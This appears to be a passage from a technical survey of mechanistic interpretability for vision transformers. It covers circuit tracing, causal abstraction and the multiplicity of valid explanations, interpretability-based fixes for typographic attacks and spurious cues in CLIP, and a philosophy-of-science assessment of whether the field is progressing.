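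A follow-up paper, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026), replaces SAEs with cross-layer transcoders, in which the features at each layer help to reconstruct the outputs of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones. On CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT, the resulting circuits scored higher on faithfulness and completeness than circuits from SAEs of the same size and sparsity. On CLIP, they scored an average of 24.4% higher on faithfulness and 22.1% higher on completeness.

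The transcoder's weights also allow a circuit that doesn't depend on any one image. If feature $s$ writes in a direction that feature $t$ reads, the dot product of the two directions gives the strength of their connection. Two features can have a strong connection and almost never be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply the strength by how often both are active. To test the result, they replaced the ten most important features for a class with their averages, for 50 ImageNet classes:

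| Average accuracy | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random features replaced | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten features with the strongest raw weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten features with the highest combined score | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The selected features clearly matter more than random ones, most of all in CLIP. The method also identified graffiti as a cue for freight cars and bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds. Both cues had been found using the residual replacement model, which relies on different tools. This agreement is encouraging, although an earlier study had already identified both cues.

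Chen and colleagues then traced image-specific circuits on the Waterbirds benchmark, one for land backgrounds and one for water, and ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen, highly active features instead lowered waterbird accuracy on land to 0.22 and raised landbird accuracy on land to 1.00. Arbitrary edits can therefore change accuracy on this benchmark as much as well-chosen ones, although here they made accuracy for waterbirds on land worse.

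Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their image-independent graphs don't fully capture causal relations and that transcoders reflect attention only indirectly. The second limitation is especially serious in a ViT, because the dot product measures only how one feature affects another within the same token. If a wheel in one patch helps the network recognise a bus in another, we can't tell from the feed-forward transcoder's weights alone how the information got there.

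## Can different mechanisms pass the same tests?

Researchers usually test one proposed mechanism at a time. A high score shows that the proposal fits the network, but a different proposal might fit it just as well. For example, circuits traced in a vision transformer from different photographs of the same class share only some of their connections. Researchers have defined what it means for an algorithm to match a network and counted the matching algorithms for networks small enough to search.

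### Swapping values in an algorithm and a network

The definition comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model correctly describes a more complicated system. A researcher writes an algorithm with a few named variables and maps each variable to some of the network's activations. The algorithm matches if changing a variable always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that this is what it means for a system such as a brain or a neural network to carry out a computation.

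Take an invented network that looks at two pixels, A and B, and says whether exactly one of them is on. It has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$, and answers "yes" if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above zero. The proposed algorithm also has two variables: P is true if at least one pixel is on, and Q is true if both are. It answers "yes" if P is true and Q is false. The researcher maps P to $h_1$ and Q to $h_2$:

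| A | B | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | P | Q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | true | false | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | true | false | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | true | true | no |

An interchange intervention is activation patching applied to the network and the algorithm together. The researcher picks a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, runs the network on $b$ but gives $h_1$ the value it has on $s$, and does the same with P in the algorithm. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (0, 0), $h_1$ drops to 0 and P becomes false, so both answers change to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs for which the two answers agree:

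$$\mathrm{IIA}(V) = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Alg}(b;\,V \leftarrow V(s)) = \mathrm{Net}(b;\,h_V \leftarrow h_V(s))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $V$ is a variable and $h_V$ is the group of activations mapped to $V$. Four inputs make 16 pairs, and the answers agree on all 16 for both P and Q.

Another algorithm could give the same four answers by using the variables "only A is on" and "only B is on" and answering "yes" if either is true. But if the researcher maps "only A" to $h_1$ and "only B" to $h_2$, swaps of "only A" agree on just 10 of the 16 pairs, an accuracy of 0.625. Four of those ten agreements were certain because the base and the source were the same input, so a wrong algorithm can still get a middling score.

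A variable rarely corresponds to individual neurons in a trained network, so researchers apply a reversible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and map the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation for $\varphi$ by gradient descent. Geiger and colleagues describe networks that judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation. Researchers found no match between the expected algorithm and individual neurons in these networks, but they found one after applying a rotation. Lepori and colleagues used the same kind of test when they swapped colour between objects in fine-tuned ViTs.

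### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the "exactly one" function. They tested every possible circuit by deleting all the other neurons and connections and running what was left. 85 of the circuits gave the right answer every time.

They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical statement, by choosing a threshold above which its activation counts as "true". In the invented network, $h_1$ can be 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1, $h_1$ means "at least one is on", and with a threshold between 1 and 2, it means "both are on". Only the first reading fits the rest of that network, but the 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each. Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and searched for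 neurons that matched them. Both algorithms matched with perfect interchange accuracy, with 159 such mappings across the two.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, though only up to about four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last ten neurons alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

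These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list the four formulas that matched one example network perfectly. Two use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation means "true" or "false", so they describe the same mechanism. A third computes the answer and then combines it with "at least one is on", which can't change the answer. The count of circuits also includes any working circuit with a spare connection added. But the same formula sometimes matched different neurons, so relabelling doesn't account for all the variety.

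### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\varphi$ can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning for an image classifier |
|---|---|
| Countable inputs | Digital images qualify, because each pixel has a limited number of values |
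| No lost information | Two different images never produce identical activations in a layer |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer |
| Enough room | The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task when nobody intervenes |

The proof works because $\varphi$ can act as a lookup table when activations identify the input exactly. For each swap, $\varphi$ can use the algorithm's answer to select activations that make the network output that answer. The match then results from the algorithm being encoded in $\varphi$, regardless of what the network itself computes.

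In experiments on Pythia language models, flexible maps matched the models to an algorithm for working out who receives an object in a sentence. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The method therefore failed the random baseline, which is more worrying than the theorem because the theorem assumes a network that gives correct answers. However, the maps failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. In a small network for comparing pairs, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, so a perfect map may exist without being easy to learn.

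Restricting the map $\varphi$ in advance makes the test informative again. When $\varphi$ was limited to rotations, the match in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model improved roughly as the model's ability did during training, whereas an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout. But any restriction assumes something about how the network stores information, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose one.

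Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a model that adds two-digit numbers has a coordinate $d$, which is 1 if the units carry and −1 if they don't, and an unrelated coordinate $t$, which can shift the answer by ten. A linear map can use the coordinates $z_1 = d$ and $z_2 = t - kd$. Swapping $z_1$ while keeping $z_2$ fixed gives

$$t' = t_b + k(d_s - d_b)$$

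If the base sum carries and the source sum doesn't, $t$ falls by $2k$. With a suitable $k$, the model's answer to 27 + 64 drops from 91 to 81, as an algorithm with a "carry" variable predicts. But the model may never use $d$ to calculate anything, because the link between $d$ and $t$ exists only in the map.

The researchers found such a link in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the two dimensions they had identified with their map lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as ablating random dimensions. Part of the model may have compensated for the ablation, but the researchers also plotted the model's answers as they moved its activations around the plane of those two dimensions. If a feature is genuine, the activations from ordinary inputs should already lie in the region that produces the matching answer. For the "carry" feature, the direction that separated the inputs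 was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

None of these experiments involved a large vision transformer. The theorem would apply to any ViT that met its assumptions, but most work on ViTs uses single directions or whole attention heads, which are far more restricted than an arbitrary map. The addition example is more relevant to this work, because an intervention on a direction can change a class score in the predicted way without showing that the network normally uses that direction.

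Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that the claim that a system implements an algorithm is weak. In their view, a good explanation must also predict behaviour beyond the cases used to find it. For example, if a child compares two pairs of objects by judging each pair separately, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces in one pair. The map that failed on new names would not pass such a test.

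### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

Several teams also arrived at rival explanations without looking for them, while studying small networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group. The elements of the group $S_5$ are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and the network has to output the result of doing two rearrangements in a row.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and favours the rearrangement whose matrix matches the product. For groups that work like addition on a clock, this mechanism accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the output scores. In one network trained on $S_5$, it accounted for only 59%.

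Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed that the network finds the answer by elimination. For example, a neuron's response might depend on whether object 1 ends up in place 3. That is determined by where the first rearrangement puts object 1 and which place the second one moves to place 3. If the two places are the same, the neuron's inputs cancel and it stays inactive. If they differ, it can become active and favour the 96 rearrangements that don't put object 1 in place 3. Enough such neurons together rule out every answer except the right one. The neurons that fitted this description also fitted the matrix account's patterns, so researchers could not tell from activations which account was right.

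Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn the explanations into mathematical proofs of the network's accuracy. Checking all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements would prove it, but a true explanation should allow a shorter proof that covers many pairs at once. They wrote a stricter version of the elimination account, but the trained weights didn't fit its assumptions closely, and the resulting proof gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. They also noted that many different weights would make a neuron's inputs cancel in the right cases, and the account doesn't specify which ones the network uses.

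This shows that the elimination account is incomplete, though the network may still work partly as that account describes. The 59% suggests that the matrix account was incomplete too. Trying to derive the network's accuracy from each explanation exposed gaps that weren't visible from the patterns supporting it. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models, so researchers can't use them to settle a dispute about a ViT-B/16.

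### Ranking explanations by their virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the dispute over permutations to argue that the field needs agreed reasons for preferring one explanation to another. They take such reasons, which they call explanatory virtues, from the philosophy of science. They consider simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary the most important. They also value unification, or explaining many observations with the same parts. For instance, two breeds of corgi have similar circuits in a ViT, so one account covering both would be better than two.

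An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if every small edit to it lowers

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Suppose an explanation takes 20 bits to state and gives the observed results a probability of 1/16. With logarithms to base 2, its score is −4 − 20 = −24. Adding an exception for photographs taken at night raises the probability to 1/4 but costs 8 more bits, so the score falls to −2 − 28 = −30. The exception fits the data better, but not by enough to justify the extra complexity.

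The calculation depends on the measure of complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability has no settled measure, and they describe a case in which counting bits instead of active features changed which SAE looked best. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can be used to choose between explanations at all, and ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. Training also may not produce the simplest mechanism, since a ViT may contain redundant heads.

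Success on new data is a stronger criterion than simplicity because it requires an experiment that could count against either account. Simplicity is more useful for deciding which accounts to test first, or for choosing between accounts that make the same predictions.

### More than one decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists explain a nerve cell's firing by its ion channels, but treat the firing as a single step when they explain a circuit of cells. Neither level is more real than the other. Similarly, one SAE might have a single "dog" feature while a larger one has separate features for several breeds, and Williams and colleagues don't think one set of features must be right. They would judge each set by how well it helps people understand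 causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

On this view, researchers must state their purpose before testing, and some accounts are still unacceptable. The false "carry" feature would be adequate for someone who only wanted to change the model's answers by ten, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which sums the model will get wrong. Different purposes also can't explain all the results of Méloux and colleagues, because they deliberately compared accounts of the same behaviour using the same criteria.

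### When two accounts conflict

The two-pixel network shows how to tell whether two accounts conflict or only differ in their level of detail. A third algorithm for it counts the pixels that are on and outputs "yes" if the count is one. This algorithm also has perfect interchange accuracy if the researcher maps the count to both neurons together. It is compatible with the P and Q account because each count corresponds to one combination of their values. A count of 0 means that both are false, 1 means that only P is true, and 2 means that both are true. The counting account is coarser and makes no prediction about swapping one neuron alone. The "only A, only B" account does conflict with the P and Q account. With (0, 0) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, it predicts that the output will stay "no" after swapping $h_1$, but the network outputs "yes".

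Redundancy can make compatible explanations seem to conflict. If two heads do the same job, two "zebra" circuits that each include only one of them can both be sufficient. The explanations conflict only if each is also taken to mean that the network depends on the head it includes. Some of the 85 circuits in the small network may be related in this way, because Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit alone, which tests only whether it is sufficient.

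When two accounts predict the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment on the network can separate them, and researchers can choose the simpler one without changing any prediction. They can rarely establish such complete agreement for a ViT. The 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet make 2.5 billion pairs of base and source images for a single variable, so any study has to use a sample. Two accounts could agree on the whole sample and differ elsewhere. Looking for inputs on which they disagree is more efficient.

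Circuits of SAE features and circuits of attention heads in ViTs seem to describe the same mechanism at different levels, but this too needs a test. A researcher could keep only a ViT's head circuit for "zebra" intact and check whether the features in the feature circuit for "zebra" are still active. If a stripe feature disappears and the network still recognises zebras just as well, the two accounts conflict, because the feature circuit implies that recognition depends on that feature.

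## What has this understanding been used for, and is the programme progressing?

A partial explanation of a network can be useful even when researchers cannot rule out every alternative. They have used their understanding of vision transformers to correct models, to look for unnoticed faults and, much less often, to learn about the things shown in the images. These successes are strong evidence for interpretability only if simpler methods do worse on the same task.

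### Removing the heads that pass on written words

CLIP's tendency to be misled by words in images is the most thoroughly studied case. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the class token at every layer of five OpenCLIP models. One probe identified the object in a photograph, and another identified the word printed over it. Information about the object built up gradually, while the word became readable only in the second half of the network, where accuracy rose steeply to more than 99% at the last layer. Attention blocks raised the probes' accuracy and feed-forward blocks tended to lower it, so the researchers searched for the responsible attention heads.

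The researchers added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to those rows. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and kept the change only if it improved accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images would have dropped by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. The procedure zeroed 8 of the 144 heads in the ViT-B and between 24 and 29 heads in each larger model.

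Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs changed by less than one point. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the words and blurs them before an unmodified CLIP processes the image. The table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet-100 photographs with misleading words:

| Model | No defence | Heads removed | Words blurred |
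|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Blurring did better than removing heads at every size and changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by no more than 0.3 points. Hufe and colleagues reply that the detector has to run on every image, whereas removing heads adds no computation afterwards, and that blurring doesn't help explain the network. Avoiding the extra computation is a real advantage, but the second point matters only to someone who wants to understand the classifier as well as use it. The comparison may also favour the detector, because the words were in three common fonts and handwriting on a sticky note might be harder to detect.

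Removing the heads also makes CLIP worse at reading. Accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 points, with ViT-B dropping from 55.5% to 25.0%. The method therefore suits tasks in which text is never useful. Classifying skin lesions may be one. When researchers added misleading text, the accuracy of a CLIP-based skin-lesion model on a melanoma dataset fell from 84.1% to 62.1%. Removing heads raised it to 81.4%.

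### Finding the same heads with random directions

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found heads of this kind in under a minute per model. They draw 16 random directions for every dimension of a head's output. Let $A_j$ be the class token's attention to patch $j$, and let $v_j$ be the vector that the patch supplies. Along a direction $u$, the head's output is $F = \sum_j A_j (u \cdot v_j)$, and each patch gets the score

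$$A_j\,(u \cdot v_j - F)$$

A patch scores highly if it receives attention and supplies more of $u$ than the average. The researchers set negative scores to zero. If patches with text then average 0.03 and the others 0.01, the text score is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. They average the text score over all the directions and suppress the heads that stand out in their layer by making the class token attend only to itself in those heads.

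In November 2026 the same team published *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the random directions with features from a trained sparse dictionary. The table combines results from the two papers, averaged over five OpenCLIP models, for two datasets on which the unmodified models scored the same in both:

| How the heads were chosen | RTA-100 (misleading words) | ImageNet-100 with edited-in words | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
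|---|---|---|---|
| No heads suppressed | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Dyslexify | 67.0 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Random directions | 71.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| Trained dictionary, text score | 70.8 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

The dictionary gave no advantage over random directions. This makes sense because an average over many directions measures the whole head, so the individual directions don't need to be meaningful. In the November paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods without a dictionary work just as well for choosing heads to suppress. The dictionary does allow another method that needs no added text. It picks out heads whose features are active on images that look different from each other, since a word can appear on almost anything. In the ViT-B/16, this method's ranking of heads had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the measured effect of suppressing each head, compared with 0.65 for a direct gradient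 measure.

Suppressing text heads helps less in larger systems. When the team did this in the image encoders of seven models that answer questions about images, accuracy on images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points. These encoders often have no class token and pass on all their patch tokens, so information about the text can reach the answer in many more ways.

### Steering and fine-tuning with sparse autoencoders

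Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, set one SAE feature at a time to a chosen strength in every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a list of 5,000 words. They counted a feature as steerable if it pushed the probability towards a few words. They found that 1,322 of 12,000 features in layer 11 were steerable, and about 100 could move all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon".

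In a sample of a quarter of the SAE's features and a quarter of the network's neurons, the features could reach about 550 of the words and the neurons about 50. The SAE gives more choice because it has 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, but an individual feature was only about as likely to be steerable as a neuron.

To reduce the effect of misleading words in images, the researchers switched off 495 of 49,152 SAE features, which lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points. They compared this SAE steering with Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token to put before the class name in CLIP's text prompt and does not change the image encoder. On three test sets, SAE steering reached 72%, 67% and 79%, against 73%, 66% and 83% for Defense-Prefix. The second set has only about 110 photographs, so the one-point lead is roughly one photograph. Using both methods together gave 73%,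 67% and 88%, which suggests that they correct partly different errors.

Steering away from misleading backgrounds helped less. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst-affected group rose from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted losses of up to 4 points in other groups. Some of the circuit-based edits described earlier achieved much larger gains on this benchmark, but in different models. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that steering with SAEs also raised CLIP's accuracy on three ordinary classification datasets without using labelled images. The gains were smaller in a ViT-L/14 than in a ViT-B/16.

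SAEs can also guide further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improves its accuracy there, but often makes it worse on some kinds of unusual image, such as paintings and cartoons. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, try to prevent this by discouraging features that the original model did not use for an image. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in the image vector during fine-tuning and $\Delta s$ the change in its SAE activations. If $s^0_k$ and $s_k$ are the activations of feature $k$ before and after, out of $p$ features, training minimises

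$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \lVert \Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta s \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_2}{p} \sum_{k:\, s^0_k = 0} |s_k|$$

The second term penalises changes that the SAE can't express, and the third penalises newly active features. The model can still change the strength of the features it already used. In one example, CLIP had mistaken a pirate ship for a schooner. After fine-tuning, the "schooner" feature was still active, but the "pirate ship" feature was stronger.

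Simpler penalties worked almost as well. An L2 penalty just limits the length of $\Delta r$, and a PCA penalty keeps the changes within a fixed set of common directions:

| Method (CLIP ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | Average of four datasets of unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| PCA penalty | 82.6 | 64.5 |
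| SAE penalty | 82.9 | 64.6 |

Morelli and colleagues call the SAE penalty's gain over direct penalties "marginal". On unfamiliar photographs from wildlife cameras, it scored 38.1 against 34.7 for the L2 penalty, but its score varied by 1.6 points over three runs. The two methods tied on satellite images. The SAE penalty also preserved more of the original features (78% against 67%), which is unsurprising because the researchers counted them with the same SAE they used in training.

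### What a successful edit leaves unexplained

If suppressing a head makes the errors disappear, that shows the head influences the answer, but not how. The same limit applies to the steered circuits.

In their November paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the words along the edge of each image with scrambled letter shapes and scored the heads again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the one from real words in the ViT-B/16, and 0.79 in the ViT-H/14. The score therefore detects heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is legible. In the ViT-B/16, even a solid or blank border gave a ranking that predicted the heads' effects fairly well, so some of its "text" heads may attend to borders rather than text.

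Hufe and colleagues could identify the printed word from CLIP's final class token almost every time, so CLIP must still distinguish words somewhere. But neither study explains how the network gets from letter shapes to "phone", or why the word outweighs the apple. An explanation of that mechanism should predict more than researchers need to know to suppress a head, such as whether the word would still fool the model if one letter were changed or if it were printed upside down.

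When steering, Joseph and colleagues raised features to a strength of 150, beyond which nothing more changed, and they suggest that such high values may push the network outside its normal range. Raising the "dragon" feature this far can produce the answer "dragon", but this doesn't show that CLIP relies on the feature to recognise dragons.

### Looking for faults nobody knew about

Interpretability should have more to offer when nobody knows what the problem is. If the problem is known to be text, for example, a text detector is hard to beat. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with evidence from language models. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's own activations. In another comparison, with 500 concepts,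 both prompting and fine-tuning beat SAEs at steering. In all these tasks, the researchers chose the concept in advance. SAEs did well when the task was to find the concept, such as what makes people click on a headline.

Peng and colleagues' explanation for the poor results should apply to images too. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier for a known property should usually do better when trained on the activations themselves. But researchers can search an SAE's features for properties they hadn't thought of, which they can't do with such a classifier.

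*Dyslexify* includes a small unplanned finding. In the ViT-B, the head with the highest text score sometimes directed far more of its attention to patches than usual, even on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs. The researchers looked at those photographs and found watermarks and copyright tags. The head detected artificially added words with an AUC of 0.887, while a linear classifier trained for the task scored a perfect 1.0. But the classifier was worse at detecting real words in the original photographs, and missed many of them, because it had learned superficial signs of the added text.

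Chen and colleagues want to automate such searches. They pick out possible shortcuts without human labels by comparing the strength of the weights between two features with how often both features are active together. The cues they reported, such as graffiti on freight cars, were already known. A more convincing result would be a list of new faults that other researchers could confirm by editing photographs, along with the number of false alarms.

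*FailSAE* (2026) trains SAEs to predict which of a vision-language model's answers will be wrong, and finds that this training makes the SAEs' features more specific to particular classes. An SAE would be more useful than the obvious alternative, the model's own confidence in its answer, if its features also explained the error well enough for someone to correct it.

### Learning about the world from an image model

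If a network predicts something specialists can't, it may have learned a pattern they have missed. One of the clearer successes in finding such a pattern used fairly simple tools. In 2021 Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues trained a network to predict survival from images of colorectal tumours, then grouped small pieces of the images by visual similarity. One group, which showed tumour cells next to fat, was strongly associated with a poor outcome. Pathologists could learn to recognise the pattern themselves.

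This work didn't need an SAE or a traced circuit, and it had a different standard of success. An explanation of a network is wrong if the network doesn't use the proposed feature, but a discovery about tumours can still be right if the pattern predicts survival in new patients. Even a perfectly faithful explanation might reveal only that the network had learned to recognise one hospital's scanner.

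SAEs could replace the grouping step by supplying thousands of candidate patterns, as they did for headlines. With so many candidates, some will match the outcome by chance, so researchers need fresh data for the final test. They would also have to show that the SAE finds patterns that simple grouping misses.

### Lakatos, Kuhn and the study of networks

Philosophers of science have asked how to judge a line of research before its outcome is known. Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that they should judge research programmes, each of which is a series of theories built around a core of shared assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists usually protect the core by changing something else. The programme is progressive if those changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after the fact.

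The core of mechanistic interpretability is the proposal in *Zoom In* that networks consist of features connected into circuits, and that similar ones form in different models. Olah and colleagues made this proposal about convolutional networks in March 2020, months before the first paper on ViTs. How their expectations fared in ViTs is therefore a reasonable test:

| Expectation from convolutional networks | Result in vision transformers |
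|---|---|
| Similar features and circuits form in different models | Held in early layers: lines combine into curves in supervised, CLIP and DINOv2 models |
| Directions are often clearer units than single neurons | Partly held: people rated SAE features as clearer, but new work on InceptionV1 has reopened the question |
| CLIP links pictures with written names, so labels can mislead it | Held: misleading words also fool ViTs, and suppressing certain attention heads reduces the errors |
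| Researchers can read a circuit from the weights | Mostly failed: attention depends on the image, and feed-forward weights give only part of the route |
| Optimised images reveal what a unit responds to | Mostly failed: the standard method gives incoherent pictures |

The curve result is a modest success, because lines and curves are so common in photographs that almost any good image classifier might learn them in this order, even if the rest of the programme is wrong. Nobody has found a comparably detailed match for a later feature such as "zebra". The failures in the table concern methods more than the core idea, but that idea is hard to test if researchers can't read the circuits.

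Work on ViTs has also produced new predictions that were confirmed. Darcet and colleagues predicted that the outlier tokens would disappear if the network had registers. Gandelsman and colleagues predicted from their labels for heads that averaging out the "location" heads would help with misleading backgrounds. Both results are progress in Lakatos's sense, even though later work complicated the account of the outliers.

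The record of SAEs is more mixed. Researchers have responded to many problems with SAEs by proposing a new variant. Archetypal SAEs look like a patch, since most of their stability came from a shared starting point. SAEs that group several directions into blocks fared better, because they led researchers to a single unit that follows a curve through every orientation, where ordinary SAEs had split the curve across separate features. Lakatos also warned against giving up on a young programme too early, so a few failed patches don't show that this one has stopped progressing.

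Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes a mature science as one with a paradigm, meaning model solutions that its members accept and shared ideas about which problems matter and what counts as solving them. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations. Olah and colleagues described interpretability as being at this early stage in 2020, and much of that description still fits. Researchers disagree about whether to study neurons, directions, blocks or heads, and two groups can both call a circuit "faithful" while measuring different things. The curve circuit is probably the nearest thing to a model solution in vision, but nobody has repeated its most demanding test, writing a copy of the circuit by hand, on a ViT.

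### Should the work continue?

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Lee Sharkey and colleagues argue for continuing the research. They acknowledge that current methods divide networks up badly and that researchers often test explanations too weakly, but treat these as problems to solve. Possible benefits include monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, predicting what they will do in new situations and extracting knowledge from them. A list of open problems can't show that solutions exist, but it gives critics and supporters something specific to check.

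Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability has the wrong aim. They see neural networks as complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and think nobody should expect to compress a very large model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They add that years of work by well-funded teams have produced little of practical use. They recommend working from the top down, by studying and directly controlling patterns of activity across the whole network.

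Some evidence from ViTs supports them. Good SAE reconstructions needed hundreds of active features per patch, while the circuits that people can read contain only a few features per layer. But the argument applies mainly to complete explanations. A few sentences can describe most of the curve circuit, and suppressing a few dozen heads removes many of the errors that misleading words cause in CLIP. Simon and colleagues agree that complexity is the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning, but point out that researchers can record every weight and activation and repeat any experiment, which few other sciences allow. They look for regularities beneath the complexity and don't expect a theory to describe everything, because a theory as detailed as the network itself would be of little use.

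In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs had done worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests to a language model, and it made SAE research a lower priority. Later that year the team argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose a task that matters, measure progress on it and try the simplest method first. Under this approach, *Dyslexify* would have included the blurring test from the start. But a method can do well on a task without explaining anything, as blurring does. Peng and colleagues would add that the choice of task largely decides the result, because tests with a known target leave out what SAEs do best.

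In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues identify six orientations within the field. Two are "pragmatic" interpretability and "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for complete understanding. The other four are studying how models learn, tracing behaviour back to its causes over time, asking models to interpret themselves, and automating the research. Barez and colleagues describe the field's scope and standards as "still evolving", and say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the safety problems that other methods handle badly.

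Very little of this debate concerns vision. The review's history of modern interpretability begins with image networks, but no chapter or section title mentions them. DeepMind's disappointing results and both large comparisons that Peng and colleagues discuss come from language models. For ViTs, most comparisons with simpler methods involve CLIP, and many of those concern misleading words in images, a problem that a text detector already handles well.
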